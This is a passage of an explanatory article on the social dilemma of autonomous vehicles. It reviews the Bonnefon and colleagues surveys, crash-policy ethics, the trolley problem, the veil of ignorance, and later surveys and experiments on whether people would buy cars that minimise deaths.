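# The social dilemma of autonomous vehicles: crash policies that minimise deaths, and why people decline to ride under them

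## The crash dilemma and the terms used to discuss it

The social dilemma of autonomous vehicles is a conflict between how most people think a driverless car should behave in a crash and which driverless car they would choose to ride in. An autonomous vehicle (AV) is a vehicle that drives itself, with no human controlling it at that moment, and an occupant is anyone riding in it, whether or not they own it. In the standard example, an AV with one occupant is travelling at the speed limit down a main road when ten pedestrians suddenly appear in its path. The car can only stay on course, which kills all ten and leaves the occupant unharmed, or swerve off the road into a barrier, which kills the occupant and spares the pedestrians.

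Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan (2015) put versions of this case to members of the public in *Autonomous Vehicles Need Experimental Ethics*. *The social dilemma of autonomous vehicles* (Bonnefon, Rahwan and Shariff, 2016), published in *Science*, reported a larger set of results. Its participants approved of AVs that sacrifice their passengers for the greater good and wanted other people to buy them, but would themselves rather ride in AVs that protect passengers at all costs.

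### Three versions of the case

A crash policy is a rule, fixed in advance, for what a vehicle does when some harm is unavoidable. The debate is mainly about two such policies. A utilitarian vehicle minimises total deaths, even if its occupant dies as a result. A self-protective vehicle puts its occupants' survival first, even if more people die overall.

Bonnefon and colleagues drew three situations, and the two policies come apart differently in each.

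| Who is at risk | Staying on course kills | Swerving kills | Utilitarian vehicle | Self-protective vehicle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Several pedestrians or one passer-by | several pedestrians | the passer-by | swerves | either course satisfies the policy |
| One pedestrian or the occupant | one pedestrian | the occupant | either course satisfies the policy | stays |
| Several pedestrians or the occupant | several pedestrians | the occupant | swerves | stays |

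The policies conflict directly only in the last row, which is why the case of the ten pedestrians gets most of the attention. The other two rows show where each policy is incomplete. A rule of minimising deaths needs a tie-breaker when the choice is between one life and another, and a rule of protecting occupants needs a further rule about everyone else when the occupant is safe either way.

A decision about one row also has implications for the others. If most people want the car to swerve into the passer-by because that saves lives, the same reason applies when the person who would die is the occupant. But a manufacturer that programs its cars to sacrifice the occupant may lose customers. Bonnefon and colleagues therefore described three aims for a policy that may prove incompatible: being consistent, not causing public outrage, and not discouraging buyers.

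"Utilitarian" here describes what the vehicle does in a crash, and a utilitarian philosopher would not necessarily recommend such a vehicle. Nyholm (2018), in *The ethics of crashes with self-driving cars*, a review of the philosophical literature, points out that if people are afraid to ride in utilitarian vehicles and AVs are much safer than human drivers, a clever utilitarian might favour self-protective ones, because more people would use them and fewer would die overall.

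### How a reaction becomes a policy

A human driver who meets ten people in the road has very little time and reacts under great stress. Goodall (2014), in *Ethical Decision Making During Automated Vehicle Crashes*, observed that an automated vehicle's sensors may read the scene in real time, but the logic that turns the reading into a manoeuvre was written by a programmer months or years earlier. The programmer was under no time pressure and could have written something else. That choice also applies to all crashes of the same type involving vehicles that run the same code.

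Goodall, a transport researcher in Virginia, illustrated the point with a case adapted from the writer Gary Marcus. An AV is crossing a two-lane bridge when an oncoming bus veers into its lane. The AV can leave the bridge, which guarantees a severe crash involving no one else. It can hit the bus head-on, for a moderate crash involving both vehicles. Or it can try to squeeze past on the right, which avoids a crash altogether if the bus corrects its course but more probably ends in a severe off-centre collision. To choose between such paths the software has to score them, and Goodall gave a primitive form of the score:

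f(X) = Σ s(x) · P(x | X)

Here X is the set of possible outcomes of one trajectory, P(x | X) is the probability of outcome x if the vehicle takes that trajectory, and s(x) is the severity of x, expressed as a number. The software multiplies each outcome's severity by its probability, adds up these products for each available trajectory, and takes the trajectory with the lowest total. Goodall thought the probabilities were the hardest part technically and the severity function was the hardest part morally.

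In the case of the ten pedestrians, every outcome is certain, so the probabilities are all 1 and drop out. If the designer counts each death equally, staying on course has an expected harm of 10 and swerving has 1, so the car swerves. If the designer counts the occupant's death as more than ten times as bad as a pedestrian's, the car stays on course. The two cars have the same sensors and brakes and face the same physics, and differ only in the weight given to the occupant's death. A designer who declines to choose a weight still sets a crash policy. For example, a car that simply brakes in its lane whatever lies ahead would kill the ten pedestrians.

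Goodall's *Machine Ethics and Automated Vehicles* (2014) explains why handing control back to the human rarely helps when a crash is imminent. American highway designers allow drivers 7 to 14 seconds (200 to 400 metres at 100 km/h) to perceive and react to an unusual situation, and a crash can develop faster than that. People also stop watching the road. In one test-track study that Goodall cites, a quarter of the participants read while the car drove itself, even with a researcher present. Goodall also argues that better engineering will not eliminate crashes, because even a faultless vehicle shares the road with wildlife, pedestrians and human drivers. For example, an AV waiting at a red light with other cars on every side cannot avoid a distracted truck driver coming up behind it.

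### Who could set the policy

Someone must choose a crash policy in advance, and one candidate is the car's owner or rider. A policy chosen this way is called a personal ethics setting. Among the proposals Nyholm reviews, Jason Millar's treats a person's car as a proxy for their ethical outlook, and Giuseppe Contissa and colleagues would give every AV an "ethical knob" for whoever is using it. The philosopher Patrick Lin called adjustable settings a terrible idea; one worry is that some people would choose theirs on racist grounds. Letting people choose might make it easier to hold someone responsible after a crash, though Bonnefon and colleagues left open whether a buyer who knowingly picked one version of an algorithm should be blamed for what it does.

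The manufacturer is the second candidate to set the crash policy, and does so by default if neither the buyer nor the law does. Goodall was wary of this because a carmaker has an incentive to protect its own customers first. It could hide that preference in a neural network (software that learns its behaviour from examples and has no explicit rules to inspect), and outsiders would find it only by analysing crash trends over a long period. He wanted developers, lawyers, transport engineers and ethicists to agree on open standards instead.

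A mandatory ethics setting is a single crash policy that the government requires of all vehicles. Its best-known defenders are Jan Gogoll and Julian Müller. Nyholm also raises the possibility of a middle course, in which the law sets boundaries and owners may choose to be more altruistic than the minimum.

The choice among these three changes the problem buyers face. Under personal settings, each buyer's self-interest determines which crash policies are on the road. Under a mandate, people who dislike the policy can still refuse to buy an AV. Bonnefon and colleagues warned that a utilitarian mandate might therefore lead to more deaths by delaying the adoption of a safer technology.

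### Outcomes and prospects

A social dilemma is a situation in which each person does better by making a choice that leaves everyone worse off if all make it. In a drought, for example, each household prefers to keep watering its garden, but the reservoir runs dry if they all do. Bonnefon and colleagues saw the "classic signature of a social dilemma" in their respondents, who wanted others to travel in utilitarian AVs more than they wanted to buy one. Strictly, these preferences meet only half of the definition. Everyone must also do worse when all ride in self-protective vehicles than when all ride in utilitarian ones, which a survey of preferences cannot establish.

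Economists' standard for testing whether "everyone does better" is the Pareto improvement, a change that makes at least one person better off and nobody worse off. For example, two children make a Pareto improvement when they swap sandwiches because each prefers the other's. A change that leaves even one person worse off fails the standard, no matter how many others gain or how much.

The result depends on when one applies the test. Judging a change ex post means looking at who actually gained or lost, while judging it ex ante means looking at people's prospects before the outcome is known. A householder whose home never burns down has lost money on fire insurance ex post, but buying it may still have been a good decision ex ante. An ex ante Pareto improvement is a change that worsens no one's prospects and improves at least one person's.

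Sacrificing an occupant is never an ex post Pareto improvement, however many pedestrians it saves, because the occupant would have lived had the car stayed on course. Staying on course is not an ex post Pareto improvement over swerving either, because the pedestrians then die. But a *policy* of sacrificing occupants may be an ex ante Pareto improvement. Before any crash, nobody knows whether they will be in the car or in front of it, and a policy that kills one person instead of ten could lower everybody's chance of dying on the road. Whether it does so for everybody depends on how people divide their time between riding and walking. Someone who is driven everywhere and rarely walks has less to gain than a pedestrian.

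The veil of ignorance, a device associated with the philosopher John Rawls, removes that complication by stipulation. People behind the veil choose a rule without knowing which of the affected people they will be, as flatmates do when they agree how to divide the chores before drawing lots for who gets which. They know less than people making an ex ante judgement. A frequent passenger judging ex ante knows her own habits and is ignorant only of what will happen, whereas behind the veil she does not know whether she is a frequent passenger. A crash policy could therefore be the rational choice behind the veil and still not be an ex ante Pareto improvement, because it worsens the prospects of some people who know that they nearly always ride. It is also not settled that people behind the veil would choose to minimise deaths. Nyholm describes an argument by Derek Leben that they would protect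 whoever stands to come off worst in a given crash, which can require a different rule from minimising deaths.

### From trams to cars

The crash dilemma comes from a thought experiment about a tram. In *The Problem of Abortion and the Doctrine of the Double Effect*, Foot (1967) asked why it can be acceptable to cause a death one foresees but unacceptable to cause one that is intended. She began with the pilot of a crashing aeroplane, who must decide whether to steer towards a less inhabited area. She then described the driver of a runaway tram who can only steer from one narrow track to another, with five men working on one track and one man on the other. Foot thought that the driver should obviously steer towards the one man, but that a judge should not frame and execute an innocent man to stop rioters from killing five hostages, although the numbers are the same.

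She explained that the driver will injure somebody whatever he does, so his duty not to injure five people conflicts with his duty not to injure one, and he should do the least injury he can. The judge would be injuring someone in order to bring aid, and the duty to bring aid is weaker than the duty not to injure. A person can therefore favour a car swerving towards the smaller number without being a utilitarian.

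In *The Trolley Problem*, Thomson (1985) gave the choice to a passer-by standing at the switch after the driver has fainted. The passer-by would kill one person by turning the trolley and would only let five die by doing nothing, but Thomson still thought he may turn it. She used "The Trolley Problem" to name the puzzle of why he may do this when a surgeon may not cut up one healthy man to supply organs for five dying patients. Writers on autonomous vehicles use the phrase more loosely, and by a trolley case they mean a forced choice between two certain harms to different people.

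Legal scholars were discussing self-driving cars by the early 2010s, and Nyholm dates the first papers on their crashes in philosophy and ethics journals to 2014, with Goodall and Lin among the earliest contributors. The crash dilemma differs from the earlier tram examples because protecting the people inside the vehicle can conflict with protecting those outside it. Foot's driver is in no danger himself. Thomson mentions that the trolley company makes its driver responsible for the safety of his passengers and of anyone else the trolley might harm, but these responsibilities don't conflict in her example. In the crash dilemma, the person at risk inside the vehicle may also be the customer who decides whether to buy it.

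The analogy had doubters from the start. Goodall called the trolley problem's single decision with known consequences "highly unrealistic", and Foot herself had noted that in real life the man on the track might find a foothold and survive. Much of a vehicle's effect on people's safety comes from ordinary driving rather than emergencies. Risk distribution is the way this ordinary driving divides the chance of injury among occupants and other road users. For example, a car that crosses the centre line to give a cyclist more room shifts some risk from the cyclist to its own occupants and oncoming traffic.

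The dilemma raises three questions that need different kinds of evidence. The first is what people prefer, for others and for themselves, and it is the only one a survey can answer. The second is whether a policy of minimising deaths would benefit everyone, and in which of the senses above. The answer depends on who bears which risks and on what people may demand of one another. The third is whether working vehicles ever face a choice between the occupant and the pedestrians, and whether their designers ever make that choice. That depends on how engineers build the vehicles and what the law allows.

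## Surveys comparing moral approval with willingness to buy

Between June and November 2015, Bonnefon and colleagues ran six online surveys of 1,928 US residents in total. They recruited participants on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people complete short tasks for pay, and paid them 25 cents each. Every survey ended with an easy question about the traffic situation, such as how many pedestrians were on the road. The researchers discarded anyone who got it wrong, typically a tenth of the sample. Younger people and men were consistently keener on self-driving cars, so the researchers adjusted their analyses for age and sex.

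| Study | Participants | Question | Answer format | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 182 | Is it more moral to sacrifice one occupant than to kill ten pedestrians? | one of two options | 76% say yes |
| 2 | 451 | Should the car sacrifice its occupant to save between 1 and 100 pedestrians? | yes or no | 23% approve for one pedestrian, and more as the number rises |
| 3 | 259 | How likely would you be to buy each type of car? | 1 to 100 | median 19 for the utilitarian vehicle with a family member aboard, 50 for the self-protective one |
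| 4 | 267 | Which programs are moral, which do you want in other people's cars, and which in your own? | 100 points to divide, three times | medians of 50, 50 and 33 for the car that kills its occupant to save ten |
| 5 | 376 | Should the law enforce the sacrifice? | 0 to 100 | average below 50 in every scenario |
| 6 | 393 | How likely would you be to buy an AV with and without such a law? | out of 100 | median 21 with the law, 59 without |

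### Approval of the sacrifice

The 76% in Study 1 has a 95% confidence interval (the range of values reasonably compatible with the sample) of 69% to 82%. The same people also rated the most moral way to program an AV on a scale from 0 (protect the passenger at all costs) to 100 (minimise casualties), and their median answer was 85. They were less sure that real cars would be utilitarian, with 67% expecting such programming and a median rating of 70. Respondents therefore expected cars to be less utilitarian than they thought cars should be, whereas science fiction often features machines that are too willing to sacrifice individuals.

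In Study 2, support for sacrificing the occupant became strong once it saved at least five pedestrians. When it would save only one, either course minimises deaths, yet only 23% of participants wanted the car to sacrifice its occupant. They may have favoured the occupant, or they may have disliked a car that swerves away from one death to cause another. Both explanations fit the result, because staying on course also protects the occupant. Study 4 suggests that dislike of swerving is at least part of the reason, since participants also gave few points to a car that swerved into one pedestrian to save another when the occupant was safe either way.

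Participants in Study 3 imagined riding alone, with a co-worker or with a family member. They rated a car sacrificing its passengers as less moral with a relative aboard than when they rode alone, but their average rating was still above the midpoint of the scale (95% confidence interval 54 to 66). The Panda's Thumb's *Trolley problem, again* (2016), a post on a science blog, compares the surveys with research by April Bleske-Rechek, who found that people are less willing to sacrifice one person for five if that person is a close relative. Part of the drop in Study 3 could also come from the number of deaths, since the sacrifice kills two people rather than one when a relative is aboard.

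### Buying the car and requiring it by law

The purchase question in Study 3 produced a much larger difference. Participants rated how likely they would be to buy a car that minimised casualties and one that protected its passengers even if it killed 10 or 20 pedestrians. The median was 50 for the protective car and 19 for the casualty-minimising car when they imagined dying in it with a family member. Science in the Classroom's *Driving on autopilot*, an annotated edition of the paper for students, adds that people were more inclined to buy the protective car if they pictured a relative inside it.

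In Study 4, participants divided a fixed budget of points among different ways of programming an AV. They did this once by how moral each program was, once by how comfortable they were with it in other people's AVs, and once by how likely they were to buy a car that used it. A car that killed its occupant to save ten people got half of the points on the first two questions and a third on the last. A car that swerved into one pedestrian to save ten got many points on all three. Participants were therefore willing to buy a car that minimises deaths if it sacrificed a pedestrian rather than its occupant.

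The score of 33 may be closer to indifference than rejection. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *A Study of Common Principles for Decision-Making in Moral Dilemmas*, reanalysed the 2016 data and describe what appears to be the same task as having three options: stay on course, swerve, or choose between them at random. If participants in Study 4 divided their points among three programs, an equal split would give each about 33. In that case, the self-sacrificing car fell from clear favourite to an average share when people considered what they would buy themselves.

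Study 5 measured support for legal enforcement rather than willingness to buy. In its scenarios, a human driver or an algorithm could sacrifice the vehicle's occupant to save 1 or 10 pedestrians. Participants judged the sacrifice about equally moral whether the human or the algorithm made it, with a median rating of 70. They were more willing to see it legally enforced for algorithms than for human drivers, but even the highest support, for algorithms that saved 10 pedestrians, was weak (95% confidence interval 33 to 46).

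In Study 6, participants imagined riding alone, with an unspecified family member or with their own child. They said whether the government had a duty to impose rules that minimise casualties, and whether they would consider buying an AV with and without such rules. Average support for regulation was below the midpoint (95% confidence interval 36 to 48) even in the most favourable scenario, in which the participant was alone in the car and ten pedestrians could be saved. Purchase likelihood fell from 59 without the rules to 21 with them, which is why the authors warn that a mandate could lead to more deaths.

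### Why the authors called it a social dilemma

Bonnefon and colleagues interpreted these answers as a temptation to free-ride. Pedestrians benefit when other people's cars minimise deaths, but each buyer would rather not buy such a car. They compared these buyers to parents who object to compulsory vaccination before school and reduce what they see as a risk to their own child while increasing the risk to others. Governments often solve problems of this kind by requiring everyone to contribute, which is why the last two surveys were about regulation.

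Accounts of the surveys often conflate three different gaps, and only the gap between what people want for other people's cars and for their own is evidence of free-riding. Only Study 4 measured this gap. The same participants judged the same program with the same budget, and they wanted it more for other people's cars than for their own.

People can morally approve of something and decline to buy it without free-riding. Someone may think that vegetarians live more ethically and still eat meat, without hoping that everyone else will give it up. The gap between approval and willingness to buy is also hard to measure, because the two scores come from different questions. Most people approve of electric buses, for example, but do not plan to buy one. Comparing two cars on the same purchase scale is more informative, and the difference in Study 3 (19 against 50) is large.

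The gap between moral approval and support for legal enforcement fits the free-rider account least well. People in a social dilemma have a reason to vote for a rule that binds them all, so a household that keeps watering its garden in a drought may still support a hosepipe ban. The survey participants did not support the equivalent rule for AVs. They may not have expected to be better off if all cars were utilitarian, in which case they were not in a social dilemma. Or they may have objected to the state demanding a person's life, whatever the benefits. Study 5 gives some support to the second explanation, since participants were even less willing to impose the sacrifice on human drivers.

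Bonnefon and colleagues conclude that people tend to agree that everyone would be better off with utilitarian AVs, "in the sense of minimizing the number of casualties on the road". The questions they report were about morality, comfort with other people's cars, buying and the law, but not about whether participants thought they themselves would be safer.

People who gave the regulated car in Study 6 a low score may have objected to dying for strangers, to government control of the software, or to both. As the paper describes it, the unregulated car had no stated crash policy, so its score of 59 does not measure willingness to buy a self-protective car.

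### Greene's commentary and the replies to it

Joshua Greene, a philosopher and cognitive scientist at Harvard, wrote a commentary on the surveys in the same issue of *Science*. He expected carmakers to face criticism whichever policy they adopted. In a passage quoted by The Panda's Thumb, he wrote that makers of utilitarian cars would be criticised for "their willingness to kill their own passengers", and makers of cars that protect their passengers for "devaluing the lives of others". Science News reported that Greene thought people had to make their own values "clear and consistent" before putting them into machines.

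Greene also wanted moral theories, or criteria for training the software, that were precise enough to determine people's rights and which trade-offs are just. Daniel Callahan, a philosopher who cofounded a bioethics institute, replied in The Hastings Center's *Driverless Cars* that his profession could not supply them. He expected buyers, insurers and regulators to manage without them. Buyers would refuse cars that seemed dangerous, insurers unsure of the risks would charge high premiums, and regulators would search hard for defects. Callahan still thought reducing harm should be a dominant value, so he disagreed with Greene more about the need for an exact algorithm than about its aim.

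The psychologist Kurt Gray found the answers less puzzling. He told Science News that people may hold conflicting values in different situations, favouring saving others when they think impersonally but themselves when their own lives are at stake. As a compromise, he suggested letting all driverless cars protect their passengers, because accidents would still fall without speeding, drunk driving or texting at the wheel. That would satisfy the buyers in Study 3, but not the public's wish, in Study 4, for other people's cars to put the greater number first.

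The surveys only partly show the inconsistency that worried Greene. Someone who buys a car they consider less moral has given in to self-interest, but may still be clear about their values. It is harder to defend wanting other people to have a program that one declines for oneself, because they have the same reason to decline it.

### Surveys in China and the Czech Republic

Sui (2023), in *Exploring moral algorithm preferences in autonomous vehicle dilemmas*, surveyed 460 people in China through an online platform and paid them 2 yuan each, about 30 US cents. In the scenario, an AV's brakes fail as five pedestrians appear ahead, and swerving will kill either the car's owner or one pedestrian. For each of four crash policies, respondents said whether they would design a car that way and whether they would buy one, and rated the policy's moral acceptability from 1 to 7.

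| Crash policy | Would design | Would buy | Average acceptability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hybrid: protect the owner if the owner is at risk, otherwise save the greater number | 83.9% | 77.4% | 5.0 |
| Rawlsian: make the highest risk of death as low as possible | 58.3% | 55.7% | 4.3 |
| Utilitarian: sacrifice the few, whether owner or pedestrian | 55.7% | 44.1% | 4.0 |
| Egoist: protect the owner by sacrificing pedestrians | 39.1% | 41.5% | 3.5 |

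The Rawlsian policy resembles the rule that Derek Leben derives from the veil of ignorance. Suppose that staying on course gives each of the five pedestrians an 80% chance of dying and the owner a 10% chance, while swerving gives each pedestrian a 10% chance and the owner a 90% chance. The car stays on course because the highest risk to any one person is then 80% rather than 90%, even though the expected number of deaths is 4.1 if it stays and 1.4 if it swerves.

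The gap that the American studies found between approving of a utilitarian car and buying one also appears in Sui's survey, but it is smaller. Sui's figures imply that about 75 respondents would design the utilitarian car but not buy it, while about 22 would buy it but not design it, a difference that is unlikely to be due to chance. For the egoist car, the corresponding numbers are about 24 and 35, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The comparison with the American studies is loose because being willing to design a car is not quite the same as thinking it moral.

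The Chinese respondents were no keener to buy the egoist car than the utilitarian one, whereas the Americans in Study 3 clearly preferred the self-protective vehicle. Sui concluded that a company selling egoist cars would meet "practical rejection" as well as moral criticism. This is doubtful, because 77.4% would buy the hybrid, and 68.9% picked it when they had to choose among the four cars, even though it kills five pedestrians to save its owner, as the egoist car does. The two can behave differently only when the owner is safe either way.

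The hybrid vehicle protects its passengers and adds a sensible rule for everyone else. Respondents may have wanted that extra rule, or they may have reacted to the wording, since the egoist option was openly about sacrificing pedestrians. Sui also presented the policies in a fixed order, with the hybrid last, after the two policies it combines. Whatever the reason, most of these buyers chose a car that would protect them at the pedestrians' expense, much as the Americans did. Sui relates this to Foot's remark that a person can admit to being a coward without intending to become braver.

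The 44.1% who would buy the utilitarian car is not closely comparable with the American figures, because that option covered sacrificing either a pedestrian or the owner. Some respondents may have chosen it while thinking of the pedestrian being sacrificed.

A Czech survey from the same period as the American ones found a null result. Zackova and Romportl (2018), in *What might matter in autonomous cars adoption*, recruited 430 people online between June 2015 and April 2016. Participants considered a scenario in which an AV approaches a narrow tunnel on a mountain road when someone crossing in front of it falls and blocks the way, so either that person or the occupant must die. One group imagined sitting in the car, while the other imagined voting in a plebiscite on how all AVs should behave.

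Of the first group, who imagined themselves in the seat, 73.3% sacrificed the pedestrian, compared with 79.7% of the voters. This is the opposite of what we would expect if imagining oneself in the seat made people more selfish, but the difference was within the range of chance (p = 0.15). Women in the first group chose their own death more often than men did (24 of 69, against 23 of 107), though this difference fell just short of statistical significance. Zackova and Romportl warned that their data were too weak to rule out a difference between the two standpoints.

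The Czech survey had no purchase question, so it does not test the American finding about buying. When one occupant's life was weighed against one other life, 20% to 27% of the Czech respondents would have sacrificed the occupant, close to the 23% in the American Study 2.

The reanalysis by Li and colleagues uses questionnaire data from the 2016 surveys, so it is not an independent replication. Other researchers have continued to use the original scenario. *Perspective-taking accessibility informs prosocial judgments in sacrificial scenarios* (Martin, Kusev and colleagues, 2025) still includes the lone occupant and the ten pedestrians in its materials.

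The Moral Machine, a much larger project, is a Massachusetts Institute of Technology website where visitors decide what a driverless car should do in a series of unavoidable crashes. According to Li and colleagues, it collected 40 million decisions from 233 countries and regions, and most people preferred to save humans, larger numbers and the young, even if passengers died. This result is compatible with the 2016 purchase finding, although Li and colleagues describe the two as contrary. Visitors to the website faced the same kind of question as the participants in Study 1 and gave a similar answer. Someone who chooses to spare the pedestrians may still want to ride in a car that would not spare them, and collecting more decisions would not reveal this because the website does not test what people would buy.

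### How far to trust stated intentions

The surveys probably exaggerate how much a crash policy would affect sales. Participants in the purchase studies had no price or rival models to consider and no money to spend. They had also just read about a crash in which the car would kill them, sometimes along with a relative. An ordinary buyer compares cost, comfort and reliability, and may never learn what the software would do in such a rare emergency. Bonnefon and colleagues, however, expected these crashes to attract wide publicity despite their rarity, and to influence buyers disproportionately because they are so emotionally striking.

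Participants were also judging a kind of car they could not yet buy, and many did not want one whatever its crash policy. Even the self-protective vehicle in Study 3 reached a median score of only 50. In Sui's survey, 45 people declined to choose any of the four policies. Of these, 18 were reluctant to buy an AV at all, and another 11 wanted engineers to avoid the dilemma through lower speeds or more reliable vehicles. People who reject every AV give both types of car low scores, which lowers the figures but does not explain the difference between them. The ranking of the two cars is therefore better evidence than any single score, and none of the scores is a forecast of sales.

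In the American scenarios, death was certain for whichever side the car sacrificed. Bonnefon and colleagues acknowledged this and gave the example of an AV that could avoid a motorcycle by swerving into a wall, with its passenger more likely to survive than the motorcyclist. Buyers may be more willing to accept a small increase in risk than a guaranteed death. Sui's results are consistent with that. Respondents read about the Rawlsian car in terms of probabilities, and it lost little support between design and purchase, although it too can sacrifice its owner.

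The samples do not represent their countries' populations. Bonnefon and colleagues noted that Mechanical Turk workers may differ from other Americans, but added that experimental ethics studies using these workers had found robust results. No published research on the site had used their materials, so participants were unlikely to have rehearsed answers. The Czech respondents had a median age of 25, and nearly half had a university degree, about twice the national share. These differences affect the exact percentages more than the comparisons within a survey, where the same kinds of people judged both cars.

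Participants might also have given moral answers that made them look good. Bonnefon told Science News that he doubted this, and the purchase answers partly support him, since a person trying to appear noble would be unlikely to admit wanting the car that kills ten pedestrians. Martin, Kusev and van Schaik (2021) instead criticise how the scenarios presented the choice, arguing in *Autonomous Vehicles* that the preference for protective cars depends on showing people only the occupant's viewpoint.

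Bonnefon and colleagues described the difference between 59 and 21 as public sentiment "at the very beginning of a new public issue". They said it was not guaranteed to persist, and thought that opinion and social pressure might well shift as the discussion continued. Their participants answered in 2015, and people who have since become used to riding in driverless vehicles might care more or less about the crash policy.

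## Experiments that change the respondent's standpoint or act out the choice

Participants in the 2016 surveys read about the crash from the occupant's side. Later researchers varied the standpoint to test whether the gap between approving of a utilitarian vehicle and wanting one depends on where people imagine themselves. Some didn't tell participants which position they were in, others assigned them one, and a few put them in a simulated street.

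### Choosing a law without knowing one's place in the crash

Joshua Greene, who had written the commentary on the 2016 surveys, helped turn the veil of ignorance into a practical exercise. Huang, Greene and Bazerman (2019), in *Veil-of-ignorance reasoning favors the greater good*, reported seven experiments with more than 6,000 participants. In the one on vehicles, participants first imagined that they had an equal chance of being any of ten people in a crash, an AV's only passenger and nine pedestrians. They would have a 1 in 10 chance of dying if the law required the car to swerve, and a 9 in 10 chance if it required the car to stay on course. The instructions asked them to answer "from a purely self-interested perspective". They then made a policy decision about the ordinary version of the dilemma, without these odds.

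The first step has an obvious answer for anyone who wants to live, so the second step is the real test. Huang and colleagues found that people who had done the veil exercise then made more utilitarian choices. The effect also appeared in a classic philosophical dilemma, a medical dilemma and a real decision about whether to donate to a more effective or a less effective charity.

The first answer might influence the second without making anyone more impartial. People might anchor on their earlier response, so that their later one stays close to it. The exercise might also give them practice in thinking about probabilities, or imagining other people's situations might make them kinder in general. Huang and colleagues report that none of these explains the effects they found, which they attribute to the impartial thinking that the veil induces.

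The vehicle experiment concerned what the law should require, and the 2016 participants had been reluctant to support a utilitarian law. The veil exercise made people more willing to support one, but someone can support such a law and still prefer to buy a self-protective car where there is no such law.

### Imagining both the seat and the street

In *Autonomous Vehicles*, Martin, Kusev and van Schaik proposed a simpler explanation of the 2016 gap. They pointed out that everyone who buys an AV is also a pedestrian after getting out of it. They reasoned that showing people only the passenger's view should have little effect on their moral opinions, which require no personal sacrifice, and a much larger effect on which car they choose to own.

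Three online experiments with 300 people each tested the idea. In the first, half of the participants read the familiar scenario with one passenger and ten pedestrians. The other half read a version in which the person described could be either the passenger or one of the pedestrians, with a reminder beside each outcome that the dead might include that person. Within each half, some participants read about themselves and others about a stranger called Sam. Everyone rated how morally appropriate it was to program a car to swerve and to program it to stay, and divided an imaginary £50,000 between the two cars. The second experiment left the stranger unnamed, in case the name had affected the answers.

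The paper gives the spending results as differences in pounds, which correspond to the following shares of the budget.

| Person in the scenario | Share spent on the car that swerves, passenger's position only | Share spent on the car that swerves, either position possible |
|---|---|---|
| Participant, first experiment | 40% | 80% |
| Sam, first experiment | 61% | 83% |
| Participant, second experiment | 44% | 78% |
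| Unnamed stranger, second experiment | 61% | 81% |

The passenger-only version reproduced the 2016 gap. Participants who read it rated swerving, on average, about one point more appropriate than staying on ten-point scales, but those who imagined themselves in the seat spent less than half of their budget on the car that swerves. When either position was possible, participants spent about four-fifths of their budget on that car. They also favoured swerving more strongly in their moral ratings, by 5.0 points in the first experiment and 4.5 in the second. The longer description therefore changed people's moral judgements and brought their purchases into line with them.

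Participants had to spend the whole £50,000, so the split does not show whether they wanted either car. The third experiment measured willingness to buy and willingness to ride separately. People who saw only the passenger's position preferred the car that stays on course, by 1.1 points for buying and 1.3 for riding. People who could be in either position preferred the car that swerves, by 2.9 points on both questions.

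Some participants in the third experiment also imagined a family member with them, and the number of pedestrians doubled to 20. In the passenger-only version, a relative's presence turned the average moral judgement against swerving. These participants favoured the self-protective car both morally and as a purchase, so there was no gap between the two. In the 2016 surveys, by contrast, respondents still morally approved of swerving when they imagined a relative in the car. In the version of the third experiment where participants could be either passengers or pedestrians, the relative made no significant difference.

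Martin, Kusev and van Schaik also concluded that moral judgements informed the purchases, based on a mediation analysis, which estimates how much of one variable's effect passes through another. In the first experiment, about half of the effect on spending passed through moral judgements for participants who imagined themselves in the scenario. But the questions appeared in random order, so many people divided the budget before they gave their moral ratings. The analysis shows that the two answers were correlated, but not which influenced the other.

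### Equal odds of being each person, or of each role

The two groups disagree about what "even odds" should mean. Suppose a participant has probability q of being the occupant. The participant then dies with probability q if the car swerves and 1 − q if it stays on course. A purely selfish person prefers swerving when q is below one half, prefers staying on course when q is above one half, and is indifferent when q is exactly one half.

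| Design | Chance of being the occupant | Chance of dying if the car swerves | Chance of dying if it stays | Self-interest favours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passenger's position only | 1 | 1 | 0 | staying |
| Huang and colleagues: equal chance of being each of ten people | 1/10 | 1/10 | 9/10 | swerving |
| Martin, Kusev and van Schaik: equal chance of each role | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 | neither |

In their review article *Moral Decision Making*, Martin, Kusev and colleagues (2021) use this difference to criticise the earlier experiment. In Huang's task, the option that saves more people is also safer for the participant, so a utilitarian answer might come from aversion to risk. They add that the instruction to be selfish may have made this problem worse. They argue that participants in their own task gain nothing by choosing the utilitarian car, so those who choose it must have another reason.

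Martin and colleagues are right that ordinary self-interest is enough to explain the answers in the first step, but "risk aversion" is not quite the right name for the problem. A risk-averse person gives up some expected money for safety, and so might take a certain £40 over a coin toss for £100. Nobody needs special caution to prefer a 90% chance of survival to a 10% chance.

The criticism has less force against the second step, which produced Huang's main finding. Rawls assumed that the people behind the veil were self-interested and used their ignorance to make their choices fair, and Huang's first step works the same way. In the ordinary version that follows, participants no longer improve their own odds by choosing to save the greater number, so selfishness could explain their answers only if its influence carried over from the first step.

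It is also debatable which version is more impartial. Equal odds of each role treat the two roles impartially but not the eleven people, because the single occupant carries as much weight as all ten pedestrians together. The economist John Harsanyi, who developed his own version of the veil, imagined someone with an equal chance of being each person affected, and Huang's task follows that model. The coin toss between roles is the better design for testing whether people choose to save the greater number when doing so doesn't improve their own chances of survival.

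Participants may not have imagined a coin toss. The scenario printed in *Autonomous Vehicles* includes the phrases "You could be the sole passenger" and "you could be one of the 10 pedestrians", but gives no probabilities. A participant who assumed an equal chance of being any of the 11 people would have a 1 in 11 chance of being the passenger. Swerving would then be even safer for that participant than it was in Huang's experiment, and self-interest could again explain the choice. The researchers did not ask participants what odds they had assumed.

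The versions about a stranger provide some evidence against this explanation. Adding the pedestrian's position still raised the share spent on the car that swerves from about 61% to more than 80%, and self-interest cannot have caused that increase because the participant's own life was not at stake. However, a participant who had come to care about Sam could have counted the people at risk with Sam's interests in mind.

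A fuller description may also make people more utilitarian, regardless of what it implies about their odds. According to the review, Kusev and colleagues had earlier found that people were more likely to save the greater number in trolley cases when the text set out the full consequences of each action. The two-position scenario contains more information than the passenger-only one, which may explain part of its effect.

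### Whose car threatens the buyer

Another problem with the purchase results would remain even if everyone had imagined a coin toss. Participants pictured themselves either inside a car or in front of it, then put a price on that same car. If they accepted this description, buying the utilitarian car would protect them when they were on foot.

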